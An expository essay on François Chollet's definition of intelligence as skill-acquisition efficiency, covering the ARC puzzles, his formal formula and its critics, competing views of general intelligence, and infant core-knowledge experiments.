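# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency versus a repertoire of learned skills

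## Two ideas of what intelligence is

Skill-acquisition efficiency is a proposed measure of intelligence based on how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because AI researchers mostly judged their systems by how well they did at particular tasks. He also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles intended to test it. Between December 2024 and November 2026, AI models went from failing the ARC puzzles, and the games that followed them, to nearly perfect scores. Whether those models have the kind of ability Chollet had in mind depends partly on an older disagreement about whether fast learning is a distinct capacity or only appears to be one when a system has already learned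 a great deal.

### Skill and learning

Chess is the usual example. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. Skill is how well a system performs a particular task at a given moment, and Deep Blue was highly skilled at chess. But it could not even play checkers, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By contrast, someone learning a new board game might lose the first game badly and the second less badly, then be beating the friend who taught her by the end of the evening. Her skill started near zero and is still modest, but she can turn a few hours of play into competence at something nobody prepared her for, which Deep Blue could not do.

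In people, skill is decent evidence of learning ability. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can also give them skill by writing in the knowledge themselves, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying practically unlimited practice. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for every situation it has met and, for a new one, uses the move for the nearest match. With enough data, such a table could play any video game well while hardly generalizing at all. A real case is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

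A score means little without knowing the system's priors (what it knew about a task before starting) and its experience (the information about the task it received while learning). It also matters how far the behaviour needed on new cases differs from what worked on the practice cases, which Chollet calls generalization difficulty. He combines these quantities in a formula. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, also warns against inferring a machine's other abilities from an excellent IQ test result, or concluding from a bizarre mistake alone that it lacks broad ability.

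The psychologist Raymond Cattell had drawn a similar distinction in 1943, when he divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, such as finding the next figure in a strange sequence. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has built up through schooling and culture, which a vocabulary test draws on. Cattell thought that fluid intelligence was biologically based and that crystallized intelligence grew out of it through learning. In 1949 he published a test meant to remove the effects of culture, which later scholars judged very hard to do. *ARC-AGI Series*, a description of the ARC tests by ARC Prize, which runs them, classifies them as tests of fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence only loosely matches Chollet's definition, though, because someone may solve an unfamiliar problem either because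 she learns efficiently or because she has seen so much that its parts are familiar to her.

### The puzzle format

ARC is Chollet's attempt at a test that can't be solved by giving a system extensive built-in knowledge or training data. The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids. A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, with each cell in one of ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets another input grid (occasionally two or three) and has to build the output, choosing its height and width as well as the colour of each cell. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the original rules allowed three tries.

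A simple invented puzzle illustrates this kind of task. Each input shows coloured shapes on a black background. The first has a green shape of four cells on the left and a blue shape of two, and its output is a row of two green cells. Many rules fit this pair. The output might always be two green cells, or it might take its colour from the leftmost shape. The second input has a single red cell at the far left, a yellow shape of three cells and a blue shape of five, and its output is a row of three blue cells, which rules out both guesses. A better rule is that the row takes the colour of the largest shape and its length equals the number of shapes, though the length could also equal the number of colours. The third input has two separate red shapes of two cells each and one grey shape of three, and its output is a row of three grey cells. This input has three shapes but only two colours,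 so the length matches the number of shapes. Red covers four cells in total and grey only three, so the colour comes from the largest single shape rather than the most common colour.

The test input contains an orange shape of six cells, two blue shapes of four cells each, and one red cell. The answer is a row of four orange cells.

Solving this puzzle requires knowing what an object is, comparing sizes and counting. Chollet restricts the puzzles to this sort of knowledge, which he models on core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space that some developmental psychologists think infants have very early. He says a typical person can solve most of the evaluation puzzles without practice. But the solver above also held several rules in mind and rejected them one at a time, and it is much less clear where that habit comes from.

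### How a language model meets a puzzle

Large language models are the most prominent kind of system to have taken these tests. The first stage in building one is pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, often with code and images, and adjust its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next.

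In-context learning happens after training, with the weights fixed. A user puts a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model continues the pattern. An ARC puzzle written as rows of digits, one digit per colour, is this sort of input.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Longer chains use more of it, and so does making many attempts and choosing among them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates this last step to 2024.

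Chollet's terms fit such a model awkwardly. When it is first given a puzzle, everything it learned in pretraining counts as priors, and the few pairs of grids, which are easy to count, are its experience. The priors are vast, and Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start from similar priors. Adult humans pose the same problem to some degree, after decades of handling objects and playing games.

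### One capacity or a large stock

The definition leaves open what makes a learner efficient. On the compact-capacity view, fast learning comes from one fairly simple, general ability. The case for this view usually starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees, as the LessWrong entry *general intelligence* does. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn physics and build skyscrapers. Those abilities cannot have evolved one by one, since no early ancestor had any use for them. So the tasks must share some underlying work that humans do better. A ship's captain and a smith seem to do unrelated jobs, but both carry out plans nested inside larger plans and correct their movements as they go. The entry leaves open how simple the shared machinery is, allowing for several new algorithms, improvements to old ones and extra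 brain size.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the bolder argument that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For readers who doubt that, he points to the whole brain, whose design has to fit in a rather small genome, and to how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming and rockets, and a person who wants to steer an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within hours. To explain why nobody has found the algorithm, Byrnes says that a short idea can still take a very long time to find, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote. He thinks large language models lack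 the core and make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering. If he is right, a high score from one of them is not evidence for the compact view.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought intelligence had no single core. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), includes the line “The trick is that there is no trick”. He held that people are intelligent because they have many imperfect methods and can switch when one fails. In this accumulated-skill view, fast learning comes from reusing a large stock of earlier skills and knowledge. *Resourcefulness* (Minsky, 2005), a draft book chapter, gives the example of judging distance. People use apparent size, overlap, shading, haze, the difference between the two eyes' images, the focus of the lens, and memory of where the object was before. Each of these fails in some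 conditions, but people rarely bump into things because they can use the others.

A stock of methods readily explains competence, but the speed of learning is harder to explain. Minsky gives the example of Jack, who learns a trick after seeing a dog do it once, while his own dog needs hundreds of lessons. Minsky suggests that Jack may in fact rehearse the trick many times in his head, where nobody can count the repetitions. Jack also rarely has to build an idea from nothing, since he can copy and alter one he already has. And he has learned how to learn, in particular how to work out which parts of what he did led to a success. A chess player gains more from a won game by working out which decision led to the winning position than by memorising the moves, because the same position is unlikely to come up again. If that is right, the speed of learning is itself partly a learned skill. Minsky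 offers all this as conjecture, but it means that one-shot learning in an adult is not necessarily evidence for the view of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view from studying innovation. His *Irreducible Detail* observes that there seems to be no general way to break all codes, and that codebreakers know many specific things about particular codes. He expects intelligence to be similar, with the quality and number of the parts mattering much more than the architecture joining them. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also disputed the lesson drawn from chimpanzees. He said that an individual human without culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee. In his account, modest improvements in watching others, imitating them and controlling fine movements let people accumulate innovations over generations.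 Both sides can therefore use the comparison between species, one attributing the difference to the individual brain and the other to inherited innovations. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated these questions in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and Hanson had not changed his mind by 2019. He said he would be moved by evidence that a better architecture multiplies a system's performance by ten or a hundred, but he would expect a gain of something more like 10%.

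Part of the disagreement may come from considering different stages of development. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines a compact intelligence as one that is not an assembly of many narrow problem-solvers. A reader's comment on the essay proposes a middle position, a general way of learning specialised problem-solvers. A newborn's learning machinery could then be fairly simple, while an adult's speed came mostly from what that machinery had built. This seems plausible but is hard to test, because it agrees with the compact view about newborns and with the accumulated-skill view about adults.

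### What each view predicts

If the compact view is right, transfer (using what one learned in one domain to do better in another) should work even between domains that seem far apart. The LessWrong entry compares this to driving, where someone who can drive blue cars needs to learn almost nothing more to drive red ones. Many tasks that look different may be related in this way, though the entry acknowledges that some are not, since programs reached superhuman Go without any general ability. The accumulated-skill view predicts that transfer depends on how much the tasks overlap. A learner will pick up a new task quickly only if it already has the component skills, however capable it seemed at other tasks.

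Yudkowsky and Soares describe two newcomers to a town, one of whom memorises routes while the other studies a map and can then drive anywhere. The example illustrates flexible learning well, but a map is also stored knowledge, so the example fits both views of intelligence. Broad transfer in a widely trained system also fits both views, because what the system has learned overlaps with nearly every task. Performance on tasks that share very little with earlier ones is better evidence for distinguishing the two views.

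Learning from scratch is a better test of the two views. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could start from random settings and reach human level on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022. On the accumulated-skill view, an untrained system should learn slowly however good its design, and speed up as it accumulates skills. A small system that solved ARC puzzles after little prior training would therefore be evidence for the compact view, provided its designers had not written the relevant skills in by hand.

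The two views also differ on whether abilities should improve together. If they depend on a common core, improving it should improve all of them at once. Byrnes expects it to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive system of his new kind to one that outdoes people in essentially every domain. Hanson expects many small advances, most of them useful for some tasks and not others. A correlation between abilities is not enough to settle which view is right. Chollet points out that people's results at running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and would yield a general factor of physical fitness, although fitness depends on many separate parts of the body. And if developers give each new model more training data of every kind, its abilities will tend to improve together whether or not it has a common core.

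## Theory: the formal definition of skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence first in words and then, in section II.2, as a formula. The formula gives priors, experience and generalization difficulty precise meanings, though nobody can measure them exactly. It also makes explicit some choices that are easy to miss in the verbal definition. One of these, about what to count as knowledge, can reverse the ranking of two learners.

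### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces, each of which carries out one task. In his example of a neural network that plays a game, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains the network, and the skill program is the finished network, which no longer learns. He thinks AI researchers have long confused the two, crediting the skill program with the intelligence of the system that produced it.

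A task supplies situations, such as chess positions or the input grids of an ARC puzzle. The skill program responds to each situation, and the task's scoring rule assigns each response a numerical score. The task also returns feedback, which may reveal the score in full, in part or not at all. In many tasks, such as chess, the next situation depends on the last response.

Training repeats a single cycle. The task produces a situation, and the intelligent system produces a skill program without seeing that situation. The program responds, and the system updates itself using the situation, the response and the feedback. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. After the last cycle, the system produces a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, this program responds to new situations. It may store information between them, but the intelligent system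 can no longer rewrite it. The program's skill is its average score in this phase.

This division suits software that writes other software better than it suits people, who keep learning while they take a test. There are two ways to apply it to a language model. If the training run is the intelligent system, the finished model is the skill program it produces. If the finished model is the intelligent system, the skill program is whatever the model works out from the examples in its input, and everything from pretraining is a prior. The two readings could give very different scores, and the formula doesn't specify which is right.

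The evaluator must also choose a scope, which is the set of tasks to include. For each task, she sets a skill threshold, θ (theta), which is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and a task value, ω (omega), which weights how much reaching that level matters. Because scores come in arbitrary units, the weight also puts them on a common scale. Without it, a chess rating of 1,500 and a score of 90% on a set of puzzles can't go into one average.

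### Information as program length

Chollet expresses how much a system knows about a task using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by its algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

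Relative complexity, written H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input. The negative of a photograph may be complex on its own, but its complexity relative to the photograph is tiny, since the program only has to invert the brightness of each point. H(s₁ | s₂) therefore measures how much more information someone who already has s₂ needs to produce s₁.

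Skill programs are strings too. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation. H(Sol) is the amount of information that the task requires. It doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run, so a short program that searches every possible chess game to its end would count as an excellent solution, even though no computer could finish running it.

### The formulas

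Generalization difficulty involves a second program, TrainSol, the shortest one that performs as well as possible in training. With some of Chollet's subscripts left out, the formula is:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing once you have the shortest program that solves the practice cases. Suppose a robot practises crossing a road on which every car comes from the left. The shortest program that gets it across safely looks left and goes. On a two-way road the robot needs a program that looks both ways, and the generalization difficulty is the share of that program taken up by the extra instructions. The difficulty is 0 if the practice program already reaches the threshold on the new cases, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

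The formula for priors uses IS₀, the intelligent system as it is before training:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol)

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. Only relevant information counts, so storing a list of French kings does not raise a system's priors for a grid puzzle. Relevant information counts even if the system cannot use it, as long as having the system would shorten the program needed to write out the solution.

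Experience is a sum over the steps of training. At each step t, the system (ISₜ) receives some data, consisting of the situation, the response and the feedback:

E = Σₜ ( H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ) ) / H(Sol)

Each term is the number of missing bits that the new data supply. Data that are irrelevant to the solution or repeat what the system already knows add nothing. But if a system forgets something and learns it again, the same bits count twice, so forgetful learners accumulate more experience for the same result.

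The formula for intelligence puts these together:

I = average over tasks in the scope of ( ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) )

The inner sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, weighted by its probability p(C). A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. In both versions, each task contributes skill times difficulty, divided by the information the system used.

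The difficulty term in this last formula is stricter than the GD above. It is H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol), which treats the initial system as given along with the practice program. Chollet includes the initial system because a developer who foresees the evaluation cases can build in the answers. The task then requires no generalization from that system, even though it may be hard to generalize on in principle.

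### A worked example

Two systems reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution has 100 bits. The generalization difficulty is 0.6, so the best program for the practice phase lacks 60 of those bits. The prepared system starts with 80 bits of the solution and gains 10 from practice. The novice system starts with 20 and gains 40. Both always reach the skill threshold, and setting ω · θ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

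| System | Priors | Experience | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.00 |

The novice scores higher because it used 60 bits in total to do what the prepared system did with 90. But it needed four times as much information from practice, so someone who watched only the practice sessions would have ranked the prepared system higher. The prepared system looks quick because it had most of the solution before it began.

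The novice can succeed with only 60 of the 100 bits because it can use any program that reaches the threshold, not just the shortest solution. Chance may also help it find one. A system that found exactly the shortest solution without help from chance would need priors and experience totaling at least about 100 bits.

The stricter version of generalization difficulty widens the gap. The prepared system lacks only 20 bits at the start, so its difficulty is at most 0.2 and its score at most 0.22. The novice's difficulty is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its score between 0.67 and 1, depending on whether its 20 bits are among those the practice program leaves out. Priors therefore lower a system's score both by adding to the information it uses and by reducing the task's generalization difficulty for that system.

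### Nobody can compute the terms

No program can calculate H for every string. If a short program could, a few added lines would make it find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. A short program would then have printed a string that, by definition, no short program can print. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) raises the suspicion that the length of Sol is also impossible to calculate. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on the string's complexity, but no general method can determine how far below that limit the true value lies.

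Gurevich, a logician, has a second complaint that I find more damaging to the ratio itself.

The length of the shortest program, H, depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes H by at most a constant, but that constant can greatly change a ratio. For example, a task with a ratio of 1 bit to 100 bits has a difficulty of 0.01. In another language, every complexity might be a million bits greater. The ratio would then be 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that required hardly any generalization would now require nearly the maximum.

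The obvious reply is to fix one language in advance, with little knowledge built in. Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. It would make scores consistent, though a different language might still rank the systems differently. Gurevich also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formulas, and he thinks the mathematics can serve as inspiration without being taken literally. Chollet himself claims little more than that. He says the framework's main value is a change of perspective on how to understand and evaluate AI.

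Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sees a more basic problem than the choice of language. What software does depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment it acts on, so a change in either can turn success into failure. He therefore objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone. He starts from Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes software, hardware and environment as one whole. On his account, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some more. This avoids weighing programs by length, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, because each can often do something the other can't.

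In practice, test builders use substitutes for the formula. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a set of unfamiliar games, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It then combines data, time, computation and risk into one number, a decision it calls "opinionated". That number is action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs on first meeting a game. Moves are easy to count for both people and machines. But the count covers only the experience part of the formula, so the prepared system in the worked example would beat the novice. The designers have to deal with priors separately, by making games that no player should know much about.

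Program length was used as a rough check that two games were different enough. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. This check is a practical measure related to Chollet's relative complexity, but it compares programs that somebody has written, and a shorter one may exist.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades several definitions of AGI by how well they could settle public disputes over whether a system qualifies. It rates skill-acquisition efficiency highly for testability because of the ARC benchmarks. That rating fits the ARC puzzles better than it fits the formula. A puzzle score supports a claim about the formula only if the puzzles actually limit the priors a solver can use.

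### Why the shortest practice solution is the baseline

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, suggests that the simplest program that solves the training cases should also do well on new ones. Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty assumes the opposite. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls this puzzling and asks why the shortest program would not be the best description.

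Chollet answers that the shortest program for the practice tasks leaves out everything those tasks didn't require. Preparing for an uncertain future takes extra instructions, as it does for the robot that has to look both ways. The blog post gives a related explanation, that with only three examples a program might be shorter if it hard-codes part of the output. In the previous section's invented puzzle about coloured shapes, a program that always prints two green cells fits the first pair of grids and is shorter than one that finds the largest shape and counts the others, but it fails on the next pair.

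This reply works well for programs that act, but it is a less complete answer to Occam's razor, which people usually apply to explanations of the world. A learner could look for the simplest explanation of what it has seen, then write a longer program to handle the other cases that explanation predicts. Simplicity would have helped the learner even though the practice program would be a poor guide to the new cases.

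Bennett's experiments offer some support for Chollet's suspicion of short programs. In tests on binary arithmetic, Bennett compared choosing the simplest hypothesis with choosing the one that restricts behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. The second method raised the rate of successful generalization by 110% to 500%. However, Bennett lists Chollet among those who equate simplicity with generality, an assumption that Chollet's definition of difficulty rejects.

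A task with zero generalization difficulty adds nothing to the score, so a system could learn a hundred such tasks from a handful of examples each and still score zero. The formula therefore measures how efficiently a system generalizes, and fast learning alone does not raise the score.

### Which tasks count

The weights given to tasks can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on a language task and 0.2 on a spatial task, while another scores 0.4 and 0.6. If each task has a weight of 0.5, the first system leads by 0.6 to 0.5. If the spatial task's weight is doubled to 1, the second leads by 0.8 to 0.7.

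Chollet accepts that the value people place on one scope over another is subjective, and that general intelligence is a matter of degree, depending on how broad the scope is, how hard it is to generalize within it and how efficiently the system learns there. He rejects an absolute scale such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses that measure as an idealized yardstick. Chollet thinks a test of AI should have a human scope, because that is the one people care about and can recognize.

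The examples in *On the Measure of Intelligence* make a fairly good case that human abilities are specialized. People are good at seeing a short route through a set of points but terrible at finding the longest one, though the two problems are much alike for a computer. They also have strong intuitions about two and three dimensions but almost none about four. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* makes the same point with physical fitness, since every human would score zero if fitness meant performance at an average position in the solar system.

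Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that if human intelligence is this limited, calling it "general" is a contradiction. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is superb at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. They report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

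They are probably right about brains, but the argument barely weakens Chollet's definition, which already ties generality to a scope, so the remaining dispute is about a word. They propose judging AI by how fast it adapts and over what range of important tasks. Someone would have to decide which tasks are important, much as someone has to choose ω in Chollet's definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical worry that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap. The paper calls this reasonable but insists that the strictness is still somebody's choice. The defence also explains failures better than successes, because a system might pass the puzzles through an aptitude that extends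 no further.

### Whether learning is the right thing to define

Some critics accept that learning efficiency matters but doubt that it is intelligence. In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) treat learning as only one of many parts of human intelligence. They define intelligence as a person's or system's maximum capacity to achieve novel goals. They prefer novelty to generalization because they consider novelty easier to identify, though I doubt it is much easier to identify when the system is a machine.

 

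A task is novel only relative to what the solver already knows, so anyone using their definition still needs an account of priors.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn faster than adults, so on Chollet's definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. If anything, the formula strengthens this objection, because an adult brings more priors to most tasks and would score lower than a child who learned at the same speed. A defender can accept the result and say that adults are more skilled while children are better at acquiring skill. That is consistent, but far from how most people use the word "intelligence".

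Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may reach 90% quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly but later overtakes the first. Chollet's fixed threshold partly answers this by comparing the two students at an agreed level of skill. The result may still change with the level, so there is no single answer to which student learns more efficiently. In Chollet's formula, every relevant new bit a system takes in lowers its score, so Chen is wrong to object that the definition assumes unlimited data and computation.

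The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. IQ tests at least have a long record of correlations with other things. For skill-acquisition efficiency, the natural answer would be that some learners consistently get more out of the same information across many tasks. The compact-capacity and accumulated-skill views differ on whether that is one phenomenon or several.

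### Learning strategies and knowledge

Chollet sorts what humans are born with into low-level reflexes and senses, strategies for learning, and knowledge about the outside world. He wants tests to control for the knowledge but not for the learning strategies, because he regards those strategies as intelligence itself, which is what the tests are meant to measure. He grants that the line between strategies and knowledge is blurred.

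The line between learning strategies and knowledge is blurred in Chollet's own examples. He counts the assumption that things are continuous in space and time as a learning strategy, and the expectation that objects persist as knowledge. These are nearly the same belief, and a learner that had one would get most of the benefit of the other. The formula doesn't separate them, because IS₀ is the whole initial system, and anything in it that shortens the solution adds to its priors.

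In the worked example, the result depends on where we draw the line between knowledge and learning strategies. Suppose that 60 of the prepared system's 80 bits are general habits, such as looking for objects, comparing their sizes and checking a guess against every example. If we count these habits as knowledge, the system scores 0.67, which is lower than the novice's score. If we count them as learning strategies, its priors fall to 0.2 and its score rises to 0.6 / 0.3, or 2.0, twice the novice's, even though both systems behave exactly as before.

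The compact-capacity view makes the line between ability and knowledge look natural, because the single ability is the strategy and everything the learner picks up with it is knowledge. Chollet seems to lean this way. According to Summify's summary of his interview on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast, he suggested that true AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, operating on a base of knowledge.

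On the accumulated-skill view, there may be no clear line between the ability to learn and what has been learned. Minsky's Jack has learned how to work out which part of what he did led to a success. This strategy speeds up his later learning, but it is also something he knows from earlier experience. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes knowledge from intelligence but describes intelligence as a "meta-skill" for creating other skills. If a learner can acquire that skill, it belongs to the repertoire too. Gignac and Szodorai record that in 1984 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys defined intelligence as a person's whole repertoire of acquired intellectual skills and knowledge, including learned ways of learning.

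So anyone applying Chollet's definition to an experienced learner must decide whether to count its general habits as priors. Counting them gives the learner little credit for what, on Minsky's account, makes it good at learning. Exempting them lets a large enough stock of general habits pass for intelligence, and the contrast between efficiency and repertoire mostly disappears. *ARC-AGI-3* asserts that human reasoning, unlike that of current models, is not bound by domain knowledge. On the accumulated-skill view, people may only seem free of it because the knowledge they use on an unfamiliar puzzle is too general for them to notice.

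Starting the measurement earlier removes part of the problem. If training begins at birth, habits a person learns later count as experience and add to the information used, whatever they are called. Only the inborn part remains in dispute. A very short learning program could not hold many bits about any task, so its priors would be low. But ten thousand lines of code, while short compared with a language model, is long compared with the rule for one grid puzzle and could hold a good deal of knowledge about objects, shapes and counting.

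## Infant studies: what people may know before they learn

In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge lowers a learner's score, other things being equal, so anyone comparing a machine with a person needs to know what the person started with. If people are born expecting a hidden object to stay where it is, a machine without that expectation has to learn it from experience, while people don't. Chollet proposes listing what human learners start with, building puzzles that require no other prior knowledge, and revising the list as psychologists find out more. He also thinks AI developers should build the listed knowledge into their systems.

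Chollet took the list from core knowledge theory. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) describes four systems that partly underlie human thought and represent objects, actions, number and space. In his version, people expect objects to hold together as they move, continue to exist, affect each other only by contact, and not pass through one another. They expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. They can compare, add and subtract small numbers, and they have a basic sense of distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

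The list of systems has changed over time. Spelke and Kinzler already suspected a fifth system, for social partners, which Chollet left out. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, Spelke (2024) counts six, adding social beings and separating places from geometry. This is a slight problem for a test that uses a fixed list, though a grid puzzle probably doesn't need the social system.

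### The drawbridge

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied infants' knowledge of objects by watching them search. Babies younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth after seeing a toy disappear under it, and Piaget concluded that for them the toy no longer existed. But getting the toy takes two coordinated actions, and his own work showed that babies only begin to combine actions like this at about the same age.

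Looking is easier for infants than searching, so some experiments measure how long they look. Infants gradually lose interest in a display they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation, and they tend to look longer at something new or surprising. Experimenters show them one event that obeys a physical principle and one that breaks it, then compare the looking times.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. Their 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, first watched the screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, in most cases until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the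 box, and came back down. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box, then returned to reveal the box intact. (A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch to an identical stage with no box.)

The infants had just watched the full swing repeatedly, so a baby who had forgotten about the box should have found the short swing more interesting because it was new. Instead, they looked longer at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible. Another 22 infants saw the same movements with the box off to one side, where the screen couldn't hit it, and showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon (1987) later extended the main result to 4½-month-olds and some 3½-month-olds in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*.

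Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a more mundane explanation. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar display to a new one, and the full swing was the familiar one. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to go through a block. Then they showed every infant all three events, plus a short swing with no block. They concluded that novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

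The 1985 control group is a problem for the simplest version of this account, because those infants had also habituated to the full swing and did not continue to prefer it. Still, a baby may look longer for several reasons, and researchers can't tell which one applied from the total looking time.

### One doll plus one doll

According to Education Week's *Q & A* (1992), the psychologist Karen Wynn tested 64 five-month-olds to see whether they could add and subtract. In the addition condition, an infant saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to reveal either one doll or two. The subtraction condition started with two dolls, and the hand took one away. Infants looked longer at the wrong number in both conditions, and Wynn concluded that simple arithmetic is innate.

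Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour several times. Simon and colleagues did so first, in 1995, and FORRT's *Addition and subtraction by human infants* lists their study as a successful replication. In a later replication, *Young infants’ visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017) tested 34 infants aged four and five months. The infants looked at the impossible outcome for 17.8 seconds on average and at the possible one for 10.4, and 31 of the 34 looked longer at the impossible one. Another 28 infants gave no usable data, which the researchers say is typical for the eye tracker they used.

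The meaning of the behaviour is much less settled. In Wynn's design, the impossible outcome always has the same number of dolls the infant saw at the start, which is one in the addition condition and two in the subtraction condition. An infant who preferred familiar displays would therefore produce Wynn's result without adding or subtracting. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed in 2002 that infants prefer both familiar displays and displays with more objects. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants a fatal flaw*, called their data a strong challenge to Wynn's interpretation. Moore and Cocas (2006) also looked for an explanation in what the infants had recently seen.

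Bremner and colleagues used their eye tracker to distinguish between the explanations. When two dolls remain after the hand has taken one away, an infant who simply likes the familiar scene should look equally at both, and an infant who has worked out that the total is wrong should do roughly the same. An infant who keeps track of each doll separately should look longer at the one that ought to be gone. Of the 17 infants in the subtraction condition, 15 looked longer at that doll. In the addition condition, where the doll in the same position belonged there, only 10 of 17 looked longer at it than at the other.

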